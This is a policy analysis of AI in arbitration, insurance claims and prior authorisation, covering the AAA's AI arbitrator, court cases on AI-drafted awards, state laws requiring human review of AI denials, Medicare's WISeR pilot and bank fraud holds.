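Construction offered plenty of past decisions, and the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, then refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*. The AAA said that starting narrow let it test accuracy and oversight, and in October 2025 it said the tool was "not yet" suited to complex or subjective cases. According to the National Law Review, the next planned area is disputes between health insurers and care providers, chosen because they are numerous and involve fairly low sums.

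The AAA extended its tool from construction disputes to commercial ones. In spring 2026 the law firm Dechert was still describing it as a construction platform, with other types of dispute to follow later in the year. By the end of 2026 the AAA was offering it for "two-party, documents-only commercial and construction cases", keeping the limits on parties and evidence.

That is a bigger change than it may appear. A commercial case can be about an unpaid invoice or about whether software met a vague specification. The software dispute has two parties and a complete file, but it may have no settled rule and few useful precedents, and an award about a leaking roof offers little guidance. However, a modern language model has learned a good deal of contract law from its general training, so the old awards may be more useful for finding its errors than for training it.

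The AAA describes how it controls such an extension most fully in *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides by its chief technology and innovation officer, Diana Didia. Before launch, the AAA compared the system's results with completed cases. Since then it has monitored the changes that arbitrators make, and it can slow or pause the expansion. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator: Trust by Design* describes a governance committee that oversees the work and a pilot in which arbitrators criticised how the system identified claims and explained its analysis. The standard in the slides is "human parity", not perfection, but they give no score.

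Parity is a reasonable standard, but comparison with old awards measures it badly. Suppose a dispute has two possible outcomes and arbitrators choose the right one 90% of the time. A perfect system would match only 90% of past awards. A system that was also right 90% of the time, but made its mistakes independently, would match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A system that made exactly the same mistakes as the arbitrators would match 100%. The AAA could learn more by giving the cases where the system and the old award disagree to new arbitrators, without telling them which answer is the system's.

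### A forged signature

A case can look standard when it isn't. In an invented example, a subcontractor claims $18,000 for extra drainage work and attaches a change order, the form a contractor uses to approve work outside the original price. The site manager's signature on it is forged. The site manager has since left the contractor, and nobody still in the office knows about the drainage work.

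The AI summarises the forged change order correctly, and the subcontractor confirms the summary. This step can show whether the AI has understood a document, but not whether the document is genuine. Rule R-6 limits both the AI and the human arbitrator to what the parties submit, so neither may call the site manager. The restriction lets each side answer everything that might count against it and keeps out stray material from the internet, but it also leaves the contractor as the only participant likely to notice the forgery.

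Suppose the contractor does find the site manager, who denies signing. The contractor can submit a written statement from the manager, so the dispute still has two parties and all the evidence is still in documents. But the award now depends on whether the arbitrator believes the manager's statement.

Rule R-10 allows the AAA to remove a case that "does not fit" the platform, without defining fit. The parties can also agree to remove a case, but the forger is unlikely to consent, and the rule does not let the contractor withdraw alone. The contractor therefore depends on the arbitrator or the AAA's staff treating the denial as a reason for removal. A better rule would refer a case to the staff whenever one side disputed the authenticity of an important document. Some losing parties would falsely dispute a document to gain time, so the AAA might ask for a signed statement first.

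If the contractor never questions the signature, an unaided arbitrator with the same papers would probably miss the forgery too. The forgery is then a reason not to decide on documents, whether a person or an AI decides. Discovering it later may not help the contractor much. In England, a party that could have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence during the arbitration may lose the right to challenge the award, and the courts apply this rule strictly to fabricated evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

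### An unusual clause

Suppose instead that the signature is genuine, but the contract says that a contractor who ignores a change order for ten days has refused it, whereas in nearly all the awards used for training, the same silence meant acceptance. The clause uses almost the same words as the common one, so the system could easily treat the silence as acceptance.

The AI may quote a clause accurately in its summary, which both sides will then approve, but misread the clause in its analysis of the issues, which neither side sees. Only the arbitrator can catch that mistake before the award is issued, and only by reading the contract as well as the draft. Afterwards, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections, but the rules restrict these to clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Courts seldom reopen an award because the arbitrator misread a contract.

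How carefully the arbitrator reads depends partly on pay. If an arbitrator who charged $300 an hour received $1,500 of the fee, that would cover five hours of work on the whole case. That is enough time to read a short contract, but perhaps not a long one with its annexes.

The contractor would quickly spot the misread clause. The AAA could show both sides a list of the clauses the draft relies on, with a one-line reading of each, without revealing the outcome. That would add some delay, and some parties would use it to reargue their case. But it would let the people who know the contract best, and have the strongest reason to look for errors, check the readings.

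A large stock of past awards does not prevent a system from mishandling unusual clauses. It may even hide the problem, because a system that handles usual clauses well will score well on a test made up mostly of them.

### Consent from both sides

Opting in gives permission for a procedure but doesn't make it more accurate. Two people can agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, for example. Consent does improve the selection of cases somewhat, because a party whose case depends on live testimony can refuse.

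Requiring both sides to consent works less well against forgers, who have good reason to agree to a process without cross-examination. The honest side agrees too, because it doesn't yet know what the other will submit. The requirement also excludes many cases that would have suited the system. A respondent who owes money and benefits from delay, for example, will refuse. If half of claimants and half of respondents would accept, independently of each other, only a quarter of otherwise eligible disputes would qualify.

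The AAA asks the respondent to consent after the dispute has begun, when the respondent knows what is at stake and can take advice. A company could instead put agreement to an AI arbitrator into its standard terms, which most customers accept without reading. Both formally count as consent, but a deployer can conclude that the person was willing to have this dispute decided this way only if they agreed after it began. Even then, the person needs to know what they are accepting, including how often arbitrators depart from the drafts.

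### Arbitrators who used AI on their own

In April 2025 John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award in favour of the video game company Valve. He alleged in the case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, that the AAA arbitrator had let ChatGPT decide the dispute. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. The award contained facts that were not in the record, including some about the games platform Roblox. LaPaglia also said that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

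LaPaglia also cited a ChatGPT response that classed the award as likely AI-generated. A law blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), called LaPaglia's claim "iffy" partly because it relied on that response. The stray facts are better evidence, though an arbitrator who follows the games industry could have added them from memory.

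The court dismissed the petition without ruling on the allegations about AI. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that federal courts need a separate basis for hearing such a challenge, and that the sum in dispute was too small to provide one. The threshold for cases between citizens of different states is $75,000. Awards in small disputes, which are the most likely to involve AI, are therefore also the hardest to challenge in federal court, although parties can still go to state court.

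A Quebec Superior Court judge did address the question in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. Their agreement allowed 90 days for a notice of disagreement. The authority last refused in November 2021, and the provider gave notice in August 2024. After a half-day hearing about the deadline, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim.

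The case looked about as standard as a million-dollar dispute can be, with a written clause, known dates and a yes-or-no question. But none of the legal authorities cited in the award existed. Mayer Brown lists them as a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. In April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator.

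Sheehan did not find that Jeanniot had reached the wrong result. The judge rejected the argument that enforcing the deadline violated public policy, noting that the Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable notice clause. An expert who checked only the outcome might therefore have approved the award, but anyone who looked up the citations would have rejected it within minutes.

Jeanniot told *Global Arbitration Review*, in remarks that Mayer Brown quotes, that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI only added citations to a decision he had already made. Sheehan inferred instead, on the balance of probabilities, that Jeanniot had delegated the power to decide. That inference is open to doubt. The annulment is easier to defend, because the parties were entitled to reasons and received invented ones. The judgment does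 not condemn all use of AI. A court has to weigh how serious the lapse was and how far it affected the award, and as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out, false citations on a minor point might not have been enough to annul it.

In the judgment, Sheehan also quotes an earlier appeal ruling's observation that decision-makers often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. Someone who receives finished reasons from an AI skips that step, even if every citation is correct. The same problem applies to the AAA's arbitrators, although they can rewrite anything in the draft. A simple remedy would be for the arbitrator to read the submissions and note a provisional outcome before opening the draft.

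The AAA's awards are legally much stronger than Jeanniot's. Sheehan annulled Jeanniot's award because the arbitrator had departed from the parties' agreed procedure, whereas parties who use the AI Arbitrator have agreed to an AI draft.

Sheehan is less persuasive on discretion. The judgment treats computer programs as too rigid for discretionary decisions because they follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result. That is true of software built from fixed rules, but a language model will readily argue for an answer about what counts as a reasonable price, and may give a different answer if someone rewords the question. The better objection is that nobody has authorised the model to choose between lawful results. German administrative law also does not allow discretionary decisions to be fully automated.

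Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would know, after the ruling, that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no obvious sign such as false citations. Probably nobody would. Courts will catch arbitrators who use poor tools carelessly, but an award won't show that the arbitrator signed a well-sourced AI draft without reading it. According to Bloomberg Government's summary, the AAA's guidance for arbitrators who use AI on their own requires independent judgment, checking against trusted sources and disclosure to the parties, but an outsider can easily verify only the disclosure.

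California legislators took up the same problem in SB 574. The version the state Senate passed in early 2026 would forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The ban's effect would depend largely on what "delegate" means. Read strictly, it might cover the AAA's "preliminary decision" even when both sides consent. But if an arbitrator who signs a decision is taken to have delegated nothing, the ban would do little to stop arbitrators from signing AI drafts they have not read.

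### An award without a human

Arbitrus.ai, which its makers offered in 2025 as a full replacement for human arbitrators, issues decisions without a human signature. It was tested on 100 hypothetical cases, which is enough to expose a bad system but too few to show that one is very good. Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and with five errors it could be from about 2% to 11%.

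The fact that the cases are hypothetical is a bigger limitation than their number. Whoever writes a hypothetical case decides which facts are true and which matter, so the record is complete. It will include a forged change order only if the writer thought of one. Such a test can measure how well a system applies rules to given facts, but not how often real files contain something that makes those facts wrong, which is the main risk when nobody looks at the case before the award.

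A replacement for arbitrators also has to produce awards that courts will enforce. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 gives the winner a short procedure for turning an award into a court judgment. The argument that AI-made awards don't qualify starts from the Act's wording, which assumes that arbitrators are people. It gives them the power to summon witnesses, and it allows courts to set an award aside for their corruption, evident partiality or misconduct. If a machine can't be corrupt or guilty of misconduct, the losing side has fewer protections than Congress intended, and a court might conclude that the machine's output isn't an award at all.

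Defenders of AI-made awards can reply that the Act does not define "arbitrator" and that its main purpose is to make courts enforce what the parties agreed. Parties may already appoint someone with no legal training, and a court could look for partiality in how the developer built the system and who paid for it. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but the protections would need considerable adapting. A losing party can ask a human arbitrator about past dealings with the winner, but would need access to training data and business records to check a model for similar ties. The court in *LaPaglia* might have given some guidance had it reached the question. The law is clearer in France, where Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, as Mayer Brown notes.

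The AAA avoids the problem by having a person sign. The signature has legal value even when the arbitrator changes nothing, so the AAA has a reason to keep it that is unrelated to accuracy. When no one needs an enforceable result, the AAA leaves the arbitrator out. Its Resolution Simulator gives one party a non-binding decision to use for planning or settlement talks, as the AAA explains in *The AAA AI Arbitrator*. According to Dechert, the simulator uses the same AI reasoning on the same kinds of documents-only dispute, so whether the AAA requires a human in these cases depends on whether the decision is binding.

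The parties could also do without the Act by signing a contract to pay whatever the system decides. If the loser refused, the winner could sue for breach. This may well work, but the winner would need an ordinary lawsuit instead of a short confirmation procedure. On a claim of $20,000, that lawsuit could easily cost more than the arbitrator would have.

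## Direction of outcome: automatic approval, human refusal

Money limits and case types sort cases before the outcome is known. A deployer can also let the system reach a provisional answer and sort cases by that answer. Under an *asymmetric gate*, the system can approve a case alone, but anything short of approval goes to a person. In the invented phone claim, the insurer's software would approve the claim and pay the $290 within minutes. If it found that the policy had lapsed, it would pass the file to a handler instead of sending a refusal.

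American health insurers appear to work roughly this way. Many treatments need *prior authorisation*, which means the insurer will pay only if the doctor gets its approval beforehand. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 insurers in 2025. Among those selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve these requests, and 12% to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). But the insurers reported their own use, and one whose software drafts refusals for a doctor to sign might not have counted that as using AI to deny requests.

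### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose a customer claims $300 from an insurer, a review costs $12 and the reviewer is always right. A system estimates the probability *p* that the claim is valid. If the insurer pays without review, it loses (1 − *p*) × $300 on average, which is less than $12 when *p* is above 96%. If it refuses without review, the claimant loses *p* × $300 on average, which is less than $12 when *p* is below 4%. An insurer that cared equally about both losses would automate payments above 96% and refusals below 4%, and give the rest to staff. If it counted each dollar the claimant lost as five of its own, the cut-off for refusals would drop to 0.8%, but it would still automate some refusals.

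An asymmetric gate allows no automatic refusals at all, which needs a further justification. The best one is that the insurer sets the cut-offs and has much less reason to guard against wrong refusals than against wrong payments, because it loses money on wrong payments and profits from wrong refusals. Wrong refusals harm customers, who, unlike the insurer, cannot choose the system, test it or switch it off.

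Requiring a person to make every refusal also limits the damage from a software fault. After a bad update, the system might overpay thousands of claims or refer more cases than staff can handle, but it could not refuse thousands of people overnight.

The case for human review is weaker when a refusal follows mechanically from a recorded fact. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year because the policy had lapsed, and the software has the date wrong in 0.5% of them. Reviewing them all costs $120,000. The 50 wrong refusals cost customers $15,000, or $75,000 with the fivefold weighting, so the money would be better spent elsewhere. The insurer could instead show each customer the date and ask whether it is right before refusing the claim. Most of the 50 customers with wrong dates would probably object, and a handler could look at their files.

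### Lemonade's gate

Lemonade, a New York insurer, decided early on to let software approve claims but leave refusals to people. Customers describe their claim to a chatbot called AI Jim, named after the company's head of claims. In a blog post soon after its launch, Lemonade said it used its claims algorithms only to decide whether to handle a claim automatically. AI Jim would "either pay claims instantly or call in the human Jim".

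Lemonade also addresses the worry about incentives in the post. It took a flat fee out of premiums and gave leftover money away, so it expected the same profit however much it paid in claims. This is only partly convincing, because Lemonade also admits that paying every claim would quickly put the company and its reinsurers out of business, so a flat fee weakens the temptation to refuse good claims but doesn't remove it.

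In 2021 a tweet by the insurer Lemonade about "non-verbal cues" in customers' claim videos caused alarm. Lemonade (2021) responded that it had never let AI reject claims and never would, because AI has shown biases across different communities. The tweet referred to facial recognition, which the company used to flag claims that one person had filed under several identities. Human investigators then reviewed those claims.

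Leaving refusals to humans reduces the harm from bias, but some harm remains because people the AI refers to staff have to wait. If the system refers 10% of honest claimants from one community and 20% from another, then out of 1,000 honest claimants in each, 100 more people from the second community have to wait and perhaps answer an investigator's questions, even if all of them are eventually paid. A deployer that automates only approvals should therefore compare referral rates between groups as well as refusal rates.

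Sean Burgess, Lemonade's chief claims officer, said in Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* that the company had automated 55% of its claims by March 2025, and that the cost of handling a pet claim had fallen from $65 in 2020 to $19. Automated claims probably make up a much smaller share of the total dollar value. If they averaged $150 and the others $1,500, for instance, they would account for only 11% of it.

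Davis (2026), in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, reports a preference among some in the industry that, taken literally, rules out automatic approval too. People with plainly valid claims would then have to wait for someone to agree with them, which would lose the main benefit of automating only approvals.

### What state laws forbid

More than a dozen American states now have laws on AI in health coverage decisions, and several of them allow automatic approval but require human review before a refusal. The clearest example is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which lets algorithms "process and approve" requests but not deny care on grounds of medical necessity without human review. It passed both chambers with no votes against. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), in force from January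 2027, likewise permits "expedited approvals".

Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). An oath seems a weak protection when the physician works for the insurer. Colorado's legislators gave a better reason, which was that a clinician is accountable for the decision. California requires a refusal sent to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor knows who is accountable and how to reach them.

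The laws differ in how large a part AI may play in a refusal. The mildest kind of rule is in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), under which an algorithm may not be "the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is stricter, although lawyers' and legislators' summaries often describe it as a rule like Nebraska's. In California, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and a licensed professional has to consider the patient's history and circumstances.

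Like Nebraska's rule, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* as introduced would only have stopped AI from being the sole basis of a refusal. A committee draft would have banned using AI even to "suggest" or "recommend" one. The enacted version says that an automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", and it exempts administrative support and fraud detection. A doctor who reads an AI recommendation and agrees with it has arguably let the system make part of the decision. But since legislators dropped "suggest" and "recommend", an insurer could argue that they meant to allow this.

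Arizona, by contrast, dropped the mention of AI from its main rule. The House version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) banned AI denials outright. The main rule in the enacted text instead requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, use independent judgment and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". This wording is sensible because it applies equally to a junior employee's note, a flow chart and a language model. Utah's 2026 law uses similar words, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

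The Georgia General Assembly also changed its approach. An earlier draft of its *Senate Bill 444* (2026) had a sole-basis ban. The final text allows AI to take part in decisions, but not to issue a refusal until a person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer participates.

The differences matter most when a doctor signs a refusal that AI has drafted, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did in bulk. The table shows how the wording of each law would apply to two such cases. No court has settled these readings, and some are open to argument.

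| State | Rule | Doctor signs the draft without opening the patient's record | Doctor reads the record and agrees with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | AI not "the sole basis" | Arguable | Allowed |
| Colorado | No denial "solely on the output" of AI | Unclear | Allowed |
| Georgia | No refusal before a review with a clinical peer | Unclear | Allowed |
| Washington | AI not "the sole means"; professional considers the history | Forbidden | Allowed |
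| Arizona | Medical director uses independent judgment | Forbidden | Allowed |
| California | AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Texas | AI may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Probably forbidden | Doubtful |

A sole-basis rule is easy to satisfy formally, since almost any human contribution gives the decision a second basis. The Texas rule is hard to satisfy if a court reads it strictly, and it could deprive doctors of a tool that sometimes catches their mistakes. Rules on what the reviewer must read, as in California and Washington, seem the most useful, because an auditor can check whether someone opened a record but not how much of a decision came from the software.

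All these AI rules cover refusals based on medical judgment, usually about medical necessity. Insurers can still automate refusals made because a plan excludes the treatment or the patient's cover has ended. This gap is defensible because many such refusals are mechanical, but it gives insurers a reason to describe a doubtful refusal as an exclusion. State laws also generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older people. Federal rules already require a health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical necessity, although a class action accuses UnitedHealthcare of using a faulty AI model to override doctors.

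Insurers' responses have been mixed. Industry representatives told a national body of state legislators in 2025 that a model law on AI in claims would be premature, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). But Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska welcomed its state's law, which includes an AI clause, in *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law*. A ban on using AI as the sole basis for a refusal probably places little burden on an insurer whose doctors already sign every refusal.

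### When a yes is really a partial no

An organisation that lets AI approve claims but requires a person to refuse them needs to define what counts as an approval. If a customer claims $600 for a stolen laptop and the system pays $380 because it classifies the laptop as old, the insurer may record an approval even though no person reviewed the $220 reduction.

An outcome is best counted as an approval if the person gets everything due under the policy, assuming the facts are as they described. Requiring that they get everything they asked for would be too strict, because every payment in the phone claim example would then go to a handler over the $50 excess. The system can subtract a fixed excess automatically, but a handler should decide whether to mark down a laptop's value, because that depends on a judgment the customer might dispute.

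Several states have laws that cover changes to requested care as well as denials. California and Nebraska restrict AI decisions to "modify" care, and Iowa's 2026 law covers decisions to "downgrade" a request. Washington requires insurers to treat approval of a less intensive service than the doctor requested as an adverse decision, which the patient can challenge.

In health insurance, a partial refusal can also come after treatment. Doctors bill with codes that stand for the type and complexity of a service. *Downcoding* means that the insurer switches to a lower-paying code or pays less for the original one. When software lowers the code for an office visit, the practice absorbs the loss, as Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims* (2026) explains, and the patient may never find out.

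Each loss is small enough to escape notice. Suppose software cuts the payment for a visit from $150 to $110. At 5,000 such cuts a year, a practice loses $200,000. If an appeal costs $15 in clerk's time and succeeds half the time, it recovers $20 on average, for a net gain of only $5.

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) responds to this by barring insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding on medical necessity unless someone reviews the patient's record. It also lets doctors appeal against similar cuts in batches. Batch appeals may be more valuable than the review requirement, because one appeal covering 500 cuts could recover $20,000, enough to justify a lawyer's time.

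Under the Act, the reviewer need only be "an employee or contractor of the insurer", so a billing clerk could do the review. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) overstate this requirement by describing the reviewer as a healthcare professional. Illinois will go further from 2028, when a person must make or review every downcoding decision, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

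Indiana also forbids doctors to submit claims through an automated tool unless a person has reviewed them. This seems fair, because billing software can raise the codes on a claim just as an insurer's software can lower them.

An approval is also worth less if the insurer can revoke it. In Nebraska, an insurer may not revoke an approval if the patient receives the care within 60 days, unless the patient has lost eligibility. Indiana generally gives insurers 180 days to reclaim a payment, except in cases of fraud. Without limits like these, a system could approve every request quickly and reverse some approvals after patients had relied on them.

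### A queue as a slow refusal

Under an asymmetric gate, the system can refer a case for human review, which makes the person wait. The referral therefore counts as an adverse decision under the earlier definition, which includes decisions that delay something the person asked for.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, pays 550 automatically and refers 450 to staff who can decide only 430. The queue grows by 20 a day. After 250 working days it holds 5,000 claims, and a new one waits more than eleven working days before anyone opens it. The system hasn't refused any claims, but if one in twenty of the people referred each day gives up on a valid $300 claim, the insurer, which also decides how many handlers to hire, keeps about $6,750 a day.

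The usual response is to set a deadline. Washington gives insurers three calendar days, excluding holidays, for an ordinary electronic request and one calendar day for an urgent one. California allows five business days, or 72 hours when there is a serious threat to the patient's health. Nebraska also treats the care as authorised if the insurer misses the deadline. Nebraska's design is the best of the three because the insurer bears the consequences of its own backlog and the patient doesn't have to complain. However, some requests that should have been refused will be approved unread, and a reviewer close to the deadline may refuse in haste.

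These deadlines all start only when the insurer has the information it needs, so an insurer can gain time by asking for another document. Washington requires the insurer to ask for any missing information within one day of an electronic request. A second Washington law from 2026 requires payment of clean claims within 30 days and regulates requests for more information, according to the Washington State Hospital Association's *WSHA and hospitals achieve success on policy bills during 2026 legislative session* (2026).

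Read literally, California's ban on AI that "delays" care could cover a tool that only sends a request to a doctor's queue, even though the rest of the law requires that referral. The sensible reading is that a referral within the deadline isn't a delay. A deployer outside health insurance could adopt the same standard by publishing a time limit for referred cases and counting every case that exceeds it as a refusal in its statistics.

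### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The largest public test of human refusal, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began on 1 January 2026 in traditional Medicare, the government-run programme. Traditional Medicare had required prior authorisation for only a short list of services. Patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need it for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for pain and some back surgery. Six technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI.

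A human clinician must review every denial, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The rule applies to denials and not to approvals, so it has the form of an asymmetric gate. The process described in the Congressional Record (2026) works like this:

1. The doctor asks the technology company for approval before treating the patient.
2. If the company approves, Medicare's payment contractor will generally pay the claim that follows.
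3. If the company refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, the contractor denies the claim, and an appeal becomes possible.
4. A doctor who skips the request can treat the patient and then file a claim, but the company reviews it before any payment.

An appeal is possible only after someone has performed the service and submitted a claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. The patient therefore has to find a doctor willing to operate without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If the main service is refused, the claims associated with it are denied too, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

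The companies' pay depends on requests "that did not result in a paid claim", according to the Government Accountability Office, quoted by Hanson. A patient who gives up therefore counts the same as one who never needed the treatment. Under CMS's safeguards, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS can also reduce or withhold payments for inaccurate or late decisions, or remove a company from the pilot.

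The usual financial penalties look too small to offset the incentive to refuse treatment. Low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns 10% of the saving on a $2,000 procedure, or $200. A poor score reduces that to $180, and if patients successfully appeal one refusal in ten, the average falls to $162. After paying $40 for a clinician's review, the company still makes about $120 from a refusal, compared with nothing from an approval. Removal from the pilot would be a strong deterrent, but only if CMS is willing to use it.

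Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials, Hanson reports. Two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix. These figures show that requiring a clinician's review doesn't keep refusals rare. They don't prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS picked these procedures in the belief that many of them were wasteful.

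Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for the foundation, says the records also describe widespread delays and reports of patient harm. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that doctors and patients described red tape and a "horrendous" trial, while federal officials defended prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. In June 2026, the office of Representative DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the numbers of requests affirmed, non-affirmed and dismissed. The number dismissed matters because a count of refusals would miss requests that were neither approved nor refused.

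The best evidence on outcomes comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the pilot's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six participating states relative to others, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Services outside the pilot did not change significantly. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) also describes the declines as significant. The procedure counts include patients outside Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

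CMS can fairly claim that the pilot cut the use of services that experts consider low in value. The study can't distinguish patients who avoided a useless injection from patients who needed one and gave up. It also can't isolate the effect of AI, because prior authorisation by human reviewers might have cut use just as much. Some of the decline may have occurred because doctors never sent requests, and no rule about who reviews refusals can protect patients in those cases.

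WISeR weakens the argument for relying on human refusal alone. That argument assumes a person will correct for the deployer's interest in refusing, but WISeR's reviewers work for companies that earn money from refusals. Nebraska forbids review companies to accept pay based on the volume of denials, or to reward or penalise individual reviewers on that basis. Any deployer that uses human review to protect people from wrong refusals needs a similar rule.

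The pilot also includes a more generous form of automatic approval. According to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026), the company exempts doctors from review for a year if it has approved at least 80% of their requests on average. This spares reliable doctors the paperwork. But the company earns fees by refusing requests, and exempt doctors no longer send requests it can refuse, so it has a financial reason to keep doctors just below 80%.

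### Who pays for a wrong yes

Automatic approval encourages fraud, which honest customers pay for through their premiums. But premiums also pay for the reviewers, so customers as a group still pay less if the saving on reviews exceeds the extra losses, as in the earlier calculation for small claims.

That may still seem unfair, since part of the money now goes to cheats instead of wages. A cheat whom the system refers to staff has lost only a little time and can try again with a different story, so the insurer needs to keep a record of previous attempts. Lemonade does this by searching for the same face under different identities, which also reduces some honest people's privacy.

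Wrong approvals are also hard to detect, because customers who are wrongly paid have less reason to complain than those who are wrongly refused. A lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that automatic payments are accurate. To check their accuracy, the insurer has to review a random sample of them.

Wrongly approving a medical treatment can hurt the patient as well as the insurer. Unnecessary back surgery carries the risks of any surgery, and an automatic approval may look like confirmation that the operation is a good idea. This is only a limited reason to keep some treatments out of automatic approval, because the patient's own doctor has already recommended the operation and an insurer's reviewer who has never met the patient is poorly placed to give a second opinion.

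### When two people want opposite answers

In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, no outcome favours everyone. If a marketplace automatically grants refunds and has a person review refusals, the buyer sees an asymmetric gate. But calling the refund an approval hides the seller's loss. The software can take $80 from the seller without human review, and a person checks only the decisions in the seller's favour.

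The marketplace can avoid this problem by paying the refund itself and letting the seller keep the money. The decision then favours both buyer and seller, and the organisation that chose the system bears the cost, as the argument for the gate requires. But an $80 refund costs far more than a $12 review, so on cost alone the marketplace would do this only for items worth less than $12.

In larger disputes, either the buyer or the seller has to lose, so the marketplace can't use the direction of the outcome to decide which cases to automate. It could instead check whether the losing side has contested the facts. An automatic refund is easier to justify if the seller doesn't answer a complaint in time, or if the courier's own record shows that the parcel never arrived. If both sides have answered and disagree, each has as strong a claim to human review as a claimant facing refusal.

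## Reversibility: fraud holds on payments and accounts

Banks let software stop suspicious payments, although every hold is an adverse decision and a rule that only people may refuse would forbid it. The usual justification is *reversibility*, meaning how fully, how quickly and at whose cost someone can undo the effects of a wrong decision. A bank can later release a payment it wrongly stopped, but may never get the money back if it wrongly lets one through. Canada's federal government also considers reversibility when it grades its own automated decisions by impact.

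Four questions help to judge how reversible a decision is:

1. Can anyone restore the earlier state?
2. How long does that take?
3. Who pays for it?
4. Will anyone notice that the decision was wrong?

Suppose a bank's software stops a customer's $1,200 rent payment. The bank can undo the hold in seconds by releasing the payment, but it may take days for someone to decide to do so. The customer spends an hour on the phone and perhaps owes a $60 late fee. If the bank sends no message, the customer may learn of the hold only when the landlord complains.

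Releasing the payment reverses the hold but may not undo its consequences. The bank could refund the $60 as well. But if the payment was a deposit and the landlord has since let the flat to someone else, the bank can't get the flat back, even though its records will show that it lifted the hold.

### Why software stops payments

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator, built from central bank data, of fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Banks have little time to stop this fraud because a Pix transfer settles within seconds and the paying bank can't reverse it. If a victim reports the fraud, the receiving bank blocks whatever money is left in the account. In 2025 this scheme returned only 9% of the value in accepted claims, mostly because the fraudsters had already moved the rest. In one case from the central bank's training material, a gang took money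 from five victims and moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The first accounts passed the money on within two to four minutes.

Each payment has to be allowed or stopped in less than a second, which is too fast for an analyst to read the case, so software decides. If it does nothing, the payment goes through, which is harder to undo than a hold. Missed fraud is also common. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, received 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025, according to MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*. About 20,000 came from people who had authorised the payment themselves.

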